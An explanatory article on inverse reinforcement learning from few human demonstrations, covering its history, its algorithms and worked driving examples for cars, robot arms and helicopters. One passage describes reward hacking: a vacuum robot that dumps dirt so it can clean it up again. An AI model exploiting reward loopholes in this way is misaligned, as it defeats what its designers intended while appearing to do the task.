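# Inverse reinforcement learning from few human demonstrations in robot and vehicle control

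## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why infer a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a person is trying to achieve from recordings of how that person acts. They express this goal as a reward function, a formula that scores each situation or each action. IRL is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score. A robot or a car can use the inferred function to plan for situations that nobody demonstrated.

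The approach suits tasks that people do well but struggle to describe, such as driving. Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow truck on a motorway, waits until the next lane is clear a long way back, passes, and pulls in again only when the truck is well behind. Another driver would have moved out earlier, into a smaller gap, so this one is evidently giving up some time for more room. A planning program needs to know how many seconds the driver would give up for each extra metre, and few drivers could say.

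### The vocabulary, in one overtaking manoeuvre

A recording of the manoeuvre is a *demonstration*. The *state* is whatever affects what happens next, here the positions and speeds of the car, the truck and the traffic around them. An *action* is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals over the next fraction of a second. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, from approaching the truck to returning to the lane. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states not in the recording.

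A *feature* is a measured property of a state, such as speed or the distance to the nearest vehicle. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features in state $s$ and $w$ is the list of weights. Suppose $\phi_1$ is the car's speed as a fraction of the driver's desired speed, and $\phi_2$ is 1 when another vehicle is uncomfortably close and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and −3, following the truck at a safe distance and 80% of the desired speed scores 0.8 per time step. Passing at full speed scores 1 through a wide gap and −2 through a tight one. If the second weight is −0.1 instead, the tight gap scores 0.9, which is more than following the truck, so changing only $w$ turns a patient driver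 into a pushy one.

The *discounted return* of a trajectory, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$, adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the car first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$; $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the car acts as well as possible after $a$. Behind the truck, the better choice between "pull out now" and "wait another second" is the one with the higher Q-value.

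The linear form has a useful consequence. Because the weights do not change along the way, they come out of the sum:

$$V^\pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

Abbeel and Ng call $\mu(\pi)$ the *feature expectations* of the policy, meaning the average discounted total it accumulates of each feature, such as speed or crowding. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner can match a driver's performance without knowing the driver's exact weights.

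### Writing the reward, copying the actions, or inferring the reward

One reason to infer a reward from demonstrations is that its weights are hard to choose by hand. Abbeel and Ng listed what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". A goal such as the driver's happiness is easy to state in English but hard to express as a function of things the car can measure.

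In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes this hand-tuning as tedious for the expert, with mediocre results that do not generalise. A hand-written reward can also contain loopholes that an optimiser will exploit and that more tuning may not reveal. A common example is a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

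*Behaviour cloning* does not use a reward. It fits a policy to the demonstrated states and actions by supervised learning. The method is simple and often effective. Its standard weakness is that small errors compound, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). If a cloned car drifts slightly to one side, it enters a state a little unlike any in the recording, and its next action is a little worse. The errors build until the car is somewhere the driver never went. Engineers can correct this by collecting more demonstrations in the states the clone reaches, but that takes more of the expert's time.

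Replaying the demonstrated path is a cruder form of copying. It can work for a robot arm in a fixed workspace, but Abbeel and Ng ruled it out for highway driving because the traffic is different each time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) keeps the reward function but learns its weights from the demonstration. Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the weights so that the demonstrated behaviour scores well and recomputing the best policy for those weights. This takes more computation than behavioural cloning, because every round includes a planning problem. The demonstration also leaves the reward ambiguous, since many rewards fit the same behaviour.

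The extra work of inferring a reward should help the learner generalise. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has a few expert routes to learn from. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help it at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that works out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets missing from every recording. Similarly, in the overtaking case, a rule to steer left when the truck is forty metres ahead is right for one truck, speed and road, but a reward that sets how much room matters relative to time still applies when the truck is a tractor or the road is climbing. It also applies when the car is a loaded van that accelerates slowly and has to pull out at quite a different moment. A policy that is optimal for the demonstrator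 may be a poor one for a machine with a different body or engine, even though the goal can stay the same.

These arguments apply to the true reward, but a learned reward is only an estimate of it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) repeats the field's usual claim that a reward is a succinct and transferable account of an agent's preferences, but qualifies it with "ideally". If a driver slowed because the road was wet and the features don't include wetness, the learner has to attribute the slowing to something else, perhaps a dislike of speed. That mistaken preference then also applies on dry roads.

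### A model of a person who is usually right

To reason from actions back to goals, a learner needs some assumption about how goals produce actions. Perfect optimality is the simplest assumption and a bad one for people, who hesitate and misjudge gaps. The common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who picks better actions more often, but not always. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

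$$\pi^E(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely, so the behaviour carries no information about the goal. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the expert's behaviour approaches optimal.

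Suppose the driver behind the truck has three options: pull out now with a Q-value of 10, wait with a Q-value of 9, or cut in front of a fast car with a Q-value of 6. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Pull out now | Wait | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

The model is useful for inference because it treats worse mistakes as less likely. If the driver waits where the learner expected an overtake, the learner should revise its estimate only a little, because waiting was nearly as good. If the driver cuts in, either something very unlikely has happened or the estimate of the driver's goals is badly off. A single action can nearly rule out a candidate reward when $\beta$ is large, but the learner needs many actions to draw any conclusion when $\beta$ is small.

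Only the product of $\beta$ and the Q-values enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predictions unchanged. A learner therefore cannot distinguish a careful driver with mild preferences from a sloppy one with strong preferences unless $\beta$ or the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance. Bajgar and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is known, as is usual in the field.

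The model also allows the machine to outperform the expert, who sometimes takes a worse action by chance, because a car that has inferred the reward can take the best action every time. But this holds only if the expert's errors are random and are rarer when they lose more reward, as the formula assumes. If a driver always underestimates the speed of cars coming up from behind, the learner will infer from this serious, repeated mistake that the driver prefers narrow gaps.

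### How people demonstrate, and what "few" means

The natural way to demonstrate driving is to drive, either in a simulator or on the road in a car that logs its sensors and controls. Two common ways to demonstrate a task to a robot arm are *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the arm from a distance with a joystick, a hand-held controller or a second arm, and *kinaesthetic teaching*, in which a person moves the arm through the task by hand while sensors in its joints record the motion. Researchers can also film a person doing the task with their own hands.

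Each of these methods takes time, though at different stages. A licensed driver can record driving quickly but has to wait for interesting events to occur. Bajgar and colleagues note that many of the risky situations in which a machine should be most reliable may be rare in naturally occurring data. Teleoperation takes practice, and somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Moving an arm by hand is more intuitive but still requires a person beside the robot for each recording. Video is easy to shoot, but it shows a human hand where the robot has a gripper, and it contains no motor commands. Gammelli and colleagues treat this mismatch between bodies as a basic difficulty of imitation, because the robot may be unable to carry out the action it has observed.

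Some demonstrations also go unused. In the helicopter work described below, a skilled pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times and the researchers kept about five.

"Few" in this literature can mean anything from one trajectory to a few dozen. Counting trajectories can understate the amount of data, because a single trajectory may be long. Abbeel and Ng learned each of their driving styles from one trajectory, but each trajectory held 1,200 samples, recorded at ten per second over two minutes of driving. Bajgar and colleagues argue that, for such frequent decisions, driving for a while in a simulator is much more natural for a human than annotating many unrelated snapshots.

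### From Kalman to the Stanford helicopters

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem, called *inverse optimal control*, in 1964: given a controller, find the cost function for which it is optimal. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit him with solving the case of a single control input. IRL itself dates from *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a short conference paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A summary on the forum LessWrong lists among Russell's motives the study of humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly, and the training of machines by demonstration.

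Andrew Ng and Russell published the field's first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The paper characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, which made the ambiguity problem central from the start. One of its three algorithms needed only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what a robot has, instead of the complete policy.

Four years later Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving. In their simulator the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic on the highway, so it kept coming up behind other cars. It could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm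 reproduced each style, and the reward weights it inferred mostly made sense. Colliding had a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. The evidence is qualitative, since there was no true reward to compare with and Abbeel and Ng picked the final policies by inspection. Their theory guaranteed performance close to the expert's, but the guarantee did not cover the weights.

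The most impressive demonstration of these years used a radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first autonomous flip and low-speed roll, along with two "funnels", steeply pitched circles that the helicopter flies sideways. The helicopter flew twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, while expert pilots keep up that accuracy for one or two circuits.

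The reward had 24 features, and IRL was meant to set their weights from a recorded flight by the pilot. The algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers followed the idea of IRL by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights of the features that differed most. For the flip, about an hour of hand-tuning gave a controller that worked in simulation but oscillated in the air. The pilot's flips did not oscillate, so the team increased the penalty on abrupt control changes, which stopped the oscillation.

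Hand-coded trajectories had managed simple helicopter flips and rolls but failed on complex manoeuvres, according to New Atlas, a technology magazine. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, instead used a small number of imperfect flights by an expert, and the helicopter performed better than the pilot's demonstrations in every case. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full procedure. Twenty minutes of general flight data gave a rough model of the helicopter that worked for every manoeuvre. The algorithm then treated the five or so good demonstrations as noisy copies of one intended path, each stretched or squeezed in time, and estimated that path. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

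The helicopter learned a trajectory this way. The reward only penalised departures from that trajectory, and a fairly wide range of such rewards worked. The paper distinguishes this from IRL, which extracts a reward from the demonstrations. The flights are strong evidence that a few flawed demonstrations can be enough for a very hard control problem, but much weaker evidence that a machine can recover the pilot's reward.

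In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) applied an algorithm that infers the trade-offs between a path planner's costs from a few demonstrated trajectories, and used the result to steer a robotic car through a parking lot.

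## How is a reward computed from demonstrations?

A set of demonstrations, however large, fits more than one reward function. An IRL algorithm therefore tests whether a reward fits the demonstrated behaviour and uses a rule to choose among the rewards that pass. The best-known algorithms differ mainly in that rule, which matters most when there are few demonstrations.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

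The easiest reward to find is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, because all policies earn the same total. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, calls such solutions "just silly". Demonstrations also don't determine the reward's scale. If a driver's policy is optimal for weights of 3 on time saved and −2 on closeness to other cars, it is also optimal for weights of 30 and −20.

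A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from *potential-based shaping*. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the best policy stays the same when a designer changes the reward as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and the *potential* $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero where the task ends. The proof is short. The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the first step adds cancels against the $-\Phi(s_1)$ of the second step, and so on down the trajectory, which leaves

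$$\sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 while the car is in the passing lane and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Pulling out then adds 4.95 to the reward, each further step in the lane subtracts 0.05, and pulling back in subtracts 5. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero however long the pass takes. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a driver who is indifferent to lanes from one who enjoys pulling out and dislikes pulling back in by exactly these amounts.

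Conversely, the theorem says that any other kind of change, apart from positive scaling, can alter the best policy in some environment. But an IRL algorithm usually has data from only one environment, where many more rewards give the same best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. The answer depends on the model of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best but not by how much, so any reward that keeps the same best actions will fit. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β reveals more, because the frequency of each worse action shows how much worse it is. That fixes the reward's scale and rules out the zero reward, unless the person acts at random. Potential-based shaping still leaves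 the fit unchanged, as does moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same. An imperfect demonstrator can therefore be more informative than an optimal one if the imperfections follow the Boltzmann formula.

This ambiguity is harmless if the robot plans in the environment where the person demonstrated, since the remaining rewards all lead to policies that are optimal under the true one, but it can do harm in other environments. Suppose that pulling out on a dry road causes a brief skid one time in ten and otherwise goes smoothly. The driver's choices depend only on the average reward of pulling out, so a learner could give skids a high reward and smooth outcomes a low one and still fit the data. On a wet road, that reward would make the car seek out skids. Skalse and colleagues proved that the data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained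 where the two environments behave differently. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, and a designer who rules this out in advance removes that part of the problem.

### Choosing by margin

The first rule for choosing a reward came from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: take the reward that best separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. In each state, the algorithm measures how far the demonstrated action beats the next-best one, and it maximises the sum of these margins. With the extra terms that lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe, the problem is

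$$\max_R \ \sum_s \Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)\Big] - \lambda \lVert R\rVert_1 \quad \text{with } |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

The zero reward has a margin of zero, so any reward with a net positive score ranks above it. The bound $R_{\max}$ stops the algorithm from raising the margin by scaling up the reward. The penalty $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero in most states. A standard linear-programming solver can solve the problem, but this version requires knowing the person's action in every state.

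Abbeel and Ng needed only the demonstrator's feature expectations. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

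A small version of the overtaking problem shows how the rounds work. The driver behind the truck can stay, pass wide or pass close, and passes wide. The two features, time saved and closeness, are (0, 0) for staying, (1, 1) for the wide pass and (2, 3) for the close pass.

If the algorithm starts with "stay", the weights that give the driver the widest margin over it are (0.71, 0.71). The weight on closeness is positive because "stay", the only policy to beat so far, has less closeness than the driver. The close pass is the best option under those weights, so it joins the list. In the second round, the weights have to favour the wide pass over both "stay" and the close pass, and the margin is widest at (0.83, −0.55), which is (3, −2) scaled to length 1. The wide pass is now the best option, and the algorithm stops because its features match the driver's exactly. The weight on closeness became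 negative only after the algorithm had tried a policy that drove too close.

*Maximum margin planning*, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, solves for the weights in one optimisation and lets the designer say how large each margin should be. In slightly simplified form, following lecture slides by Songhwai Oh, the problem is

$$\min_{w,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_i \zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f(\tau_i) + \zeta_i \ \ge\ \max_{\tau}\big[\,w\cdot f(\tau) + \ell_i(\tau)\,\big]$$

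Here $f(\tau)$ is the total of each feature over trajectory $\tau$, and $\ell_i(\tau)$ grows with the difference between $\tau$ and demonstration $i$. Each demonstration must score at least $\ell_i(\tau)$ higher than every alternative $\tau$. The slack $\zeta_i$ allows a flawed demonstration to miss that target, with a penalty set by $C$. The algorithm picks the smallest weights that meet the constraints.

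If the wide pass has to beat both alternatives by at least 1, with no slack, the answer is again (3, −2). If the designer considers passing close a more serious departure and requires a margin of 2 over it, the answer becomes (4, −3), even though the driver's behavior is the same. With a single demonstration, the designer's choice of margin determines how cautious the learned reward is.

### Choosing by maximum entropy

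Matching average features does not settle how to behave. If time saved were the only feature, a driver who always passed wide would have the same average as one who alternated between staying and passing dangerously close. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this with a rule from statistics: among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the averages allow. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has the form

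$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau')\big)$$

It resembles the Boltzmann formula for single actions, applied here to whole trajectories. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is simple:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \bar f_{\text{demo}} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[f(\tau)\big]$$

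The algorithm adjusts the reward weights using the difference between the demonstrated feature counts and the counts that the current weights predict. If people in the recordings keep more distance than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on distance. It stops when the predicted and demonstrated counts match.

Suppose a driver meets ten slow trucks, passes wide six times, stays behind twice and passes close twice. The demonstrated averages are 1.0 for time saved and 1.2 for closeness. With both weights at zero, the three options are equally likely and the predicted averages are 1.0 and 1.33. The gradient is (0, −0.13), so the first step gives closeness a small negative weight. This makes the close pass less likely, which also lowers the predicted time saved, so the next step raises the weight on time. The weights converge to about (3.3, −2.2), where the model gives the wide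 pass a probability of 60% and each alternative 20%.

With only one wide pass to learn from, the algorithm never converges. Weights of (3, −2) give the wide pass a probability of 58%, and (15, −10) give it 99%. Larger weights in that direction always fit better, so the algorithm keeps increasing them and infers an extremely strong preference from one choice. Practical versions avoid this by penalising large weights. When demonstrations are few, the size of that penalty largely determines how strong the learned preferences are.

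Ziebart later extended the method to environments where actions have random results and called the extension *maximum causal entropy*. Skalse and colleagues found that this extension leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the Boltzmann-rational model.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The methods above return one set of weights, with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer. Their method gives each candidate reward a prior probability $P(R)$ and updates it with Bayes' rule. The result is a *posterior over rewards*, the probability of each candidate once the demonstrations are in. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the usual form is

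$$P(R \mid D)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a;R)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a';R)\big)}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrated states and actions. The product is the likelihood, and it is high for rewards under which the person's actions look sensible. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the task, a prior concentrated near zero when most states should not matter, and one that favours extreme values when a few goal states stand out. They also proved that the first algorithm of Ng and Russell is a special case: it returns the most probable reward under a prior of the concentrated kind, if the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. The penalty $\lambda$ in that algorithm had been acting as a prior all along.

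Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic problem, because it would mean adding up the likelihood over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it instead, with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward and compute its best policy.
2. Propose a slightly different reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes a few steps of planning.
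4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. Move to the new reward if it is more probable, and otherwise move with a probability equal to their ratio.
5. Repeat from step 2 and record the rewards visited.

After enough steps, the walk visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the intractable sum cancels.

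Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot loses the least on average if it plans with the mean of the posterior over rewards. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value across all the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrations from two kinds of competent but not optimal simulated agent rather than from people. It recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

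### One wide pass, then another

In the truck problem, suppose the learner considers three candidate weightings of time saved and closeness: cautious (1, −2), moderate (2, −1) and hurried (3, −1). The three have equal prior probabilities, and β is 1. There is only one decision, so each option's Q-value is the weighted sum of its features. Under the moderate weights, staying scores 0 and both passes score 1, so the probability of the wide pass is $e/(1+2e)$, or 0.42.

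| Weights | Score: stay, wide, close | Probability of a wide pass | Posterior after 1 wide pass | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0, −1, −4 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| (2, −1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| (3, −1) | 0, 2, 3 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

One wide pass raises the moderate candidate's probability from 33% to 45%, and a second raises it to 56%. Each wide pass multiplies its odds against either of the other candidates by the same factor, about 1.6. The cautious and hurried candidates stay almost level because they predict a wide pass about equally often, so no number of wide passes will do much to show whether a driver who isn't moderate is cautious or hurried.

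One choice in a new situation can separate candidates that repeated passes in the old one could not. Suppose that after the first wide pass, the driver meets another truck with only a tight gap available and stays behind it rather than passing close. The probability of staying was 98% under the cautious candidate, 27% under the moderate one and 5% under the hurried one. The posterior probabilities of the three candidates become 67%, 29% and 3%, respectively.

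The last column of the table shows a risk of repeating the same demonstration. After ten wide passes, the posterior puts 98% probability on the moderate weights, yet those weights give ten wide passes in a row a probability of about one in 5,500. They also give the close pass the same reward as the wide pass, although the driver has never passed close. The weights (3, −2), which both margin methods selected, clearly favour the wide pass, but they were not among the candidates. Because a posterior only compares the candidates with one another, it can put nearly all its probability on one of them even when all are wrong.

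Planning with the mean weights gives some protection here. After one wide pass, the mean weights are about (1.99, −1.28). Under these weights, the wide pass scores 0.71, the close pass 0.15 and staying 0, so the robot passes wide even though none of the three candidates alone would make that the clear choice. After ten passes, the mean has moved almost onto the moderate candidate, and the advantage of the wide pass over the close one has shrunk from 0.57 to 0.02. The extra demonstrations have weakened the robot's preference for the demonstrated behaviour. A finer grid of candidates would avoid this but would require more computation.

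The formula also treats the ten passes as independent evidence. If they came from one driver on one quiet afternoon, they probably contain less information than ten independent passes would.

### Cars and robot arms

With three options, the sum $Z(w)$ has three terms. A real car can follow infinitely many paths at infinitely many speeds, so the sum becomes an integral over every trajectory it could have driven. Researchers either estimate this integral from a sample of trajectories or approximate it locally.

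In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) sampled alternative trajectories for each recorded drive. Their program first generates collision-free paths with the same start and goal as the drive, then smooths them into paths a car can follow, and finally gives each path a range of speed profiles. At a junction, it generates separate profiles for yielding and for going first. It then resamples the set so that each region of feature space has roughly the same number of trajectories, because a crowded region would otherwise distort the probabilities. The gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the predicted ones, but the prediction is now a weighted average over the sample. A penalty on the size of the reward weights compensates for errors in the choice of features.

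The team learned a reward from 80 recorded drives through one roundabout and 150 pairs of interacting cars at another, and reported that it predicted held-out drives more accurately than two earlier methods. Both datasets are much larger than the few demonstrations a robot's owner could provide. The learned reward is also an average over many drivers, because the team modeled them as sharing one reward.

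*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) introduced the local approach. It approximates the reward near the demonstrated trajectory by a quadratic function, for which the integral has an exact formula. The learner then looks for weights that put the demonstration near a sharp peak of that function. A demonstration only has to be better than nearby trajectories, not the best overall. Wu and colleagues object that ordinary traffic often fails even this weaker condition, particularly when the designer does not know the right features, and that the calculation becomes slow for long trajectories. The approximation also ignores any alternative far from the demonstration, such as passing the truck on the other side.

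A more recent method keeps the sample very small. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, start from one demonstration and a cost function with small, equal weights. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) The algorithm then repeats a loop:

1. An optimal-control solver, a program that finds the cheapest trajectory for a given cost, produces a trajectory for the current weights.
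2. The algorithm looks for a small change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable than the trajectories produced so far. The more probable a trajectory is under the current weights, the more it counts.
3. It tries the change and runs the solver again. If the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration, in its features or in its cost, the change stands. If not, the algorithm cuts the change to a quarter and tries again, up to ten times.

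Early weights are poor and produce bad trajectories, but the mistakes in those trajectories help the algorithm learn. On a simulated seven-joint robot arm with four box obstacles, the first trajectories went straight for the goal and hit the boxes, so the algorithm learned that the obstacles mattered. Earlier methods used random variations on the demonstration, which stay close to a path that avoids the boxes and so don't provide this information. The new method needed 14 sampled trajectories to set 37 weights and took 22 seconds. An older method that rescales the costs as it learns used 55 trajectories and took 51 seconds. Another method used 20 trajectories, took 100 seconds and left the arm almost motionless.

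The arm's learned movement cost 14% more than the best possible one under the cost function that generated the demonstration, compared with 18% more for the method with 55 samples. When the researchers moved the boxes and the goal, the learned movement cost twice the optimum. But it avoided the boxes, while the movement with the lowest cost ran into them because the researchers had tuned the original cost function for the first layout.

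The "minimal observations" in the title are these computer-generated trajectories. The competing methods also learned from a single demonstration, so the experiment shows that the method saves computation rather than human effort. The demonstration also came from a solver, which used the same features the learner was given. A person's movement would contain errors and depend on things missing from the feature list.

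### Bayesian inference at a larger scale

Methods that estimate one set of weights have reached real traffic, while Bayesian methods long remained confined to small problems. PolicyWalk has to solve a planning problem again and again as it moves from one reward to the next. Newer methods avoid most of that work by reversing the direction of the calculation. Finding the optimal Q-values for a reward takes a full round of planning, but finding the reward for a set of optimal Q-values takes one subtraction:

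$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

An action's value, or Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value from the Q-value gives the reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this in ValueWalk, a method that samples Q-values and converts them to rewards. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk and was the first sampling method of this kind to work in continuous state spaces, though sampling remains slow when there are many dimensions.

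Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace sampling with *variational inference*, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by gradient descent. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value of any action in any state. The network also outputs a code that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. Treating the Q-values as independent would misrepresent the learner's uncertainty, because demonstrations provide information only about the differences between them. If every option behind the truck became better by the same amount, the driver would behave exactly as before.

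Training balances the probability of the demonstrated actions under the uncertain Q-values against a penalty for implied rewards that differ from the prior. Neither term has an exact formula, so the method uses approximations that keep every distribution Gaussian. It assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. It works best with some additional trajectories, which need not come from an expert, because training adjusts the posterior only where there are data, and uncertainty is most useful in states the expert never visited.

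The team reports strong performance in grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, a highway-driving simulator and two Atari games. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. An earlier variational method also scaled well but kept only a single estimate of the Q-values, so it understated how uncertain the reward was. When a robot has few demonstrations, a major reason to use a Bayesian method is to get a good estimate of that uncertainty.

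### Averaging without favouring a policy

A Bayesian learner with few demonstrations depends heavily on its prior, and a prior that looks neutral may still favor some behaviors over others. Suppose the prior makes each weight in the truck problem equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Staying is then the best option for 46% of the possible weights, the close pass for 48%, and the wide pass for only 6%. The learner therefore starts, before any driving data, with a low probability that the driver prefers the wide pass.

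Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that the standard uniform prior over rewards has this kind of bias. They consider a robot that must act in a new environment, perhaps under new constraints, using only the demonstrations. It could pick any reward that fits them, which may work badly, or guard against the worst reward that fits, which can make it too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli instead average the rewards that fit, choosing the set of rewards so that every policy the expert might have shown gets an equal share.

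The average reward in that set, its *centroid*, turns out to have a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic expert it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the expert visited, and 0 for the other actions there. For a Boltzmann-rational expert it is

$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The driver who passed wide six times in ten and chose each alternative twice gives a reward of 0 for passing wide and −1.10 for either of the others. A program can calculate this by counting, with no sampling and no planning. The formulas require finitely many states and the right model of the expert, and the Boltzmann one also requires that the expert can reach every state. If the model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal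 under the expert's true reward.

The reward works less well in a new environment. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that the "right" action moved the agent left. The resulting policies mostly tried to replay the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, because the formula rewards the action itself, whatever its effect. In a car whose steering worked backwards, it would still reward the driver's original steering movements. The formula averages over all the rewards that fit the data without favouring the more plausible ones, so a robot meant to pursue the same goal by different means needs more structure, such as features that describe outcomes.

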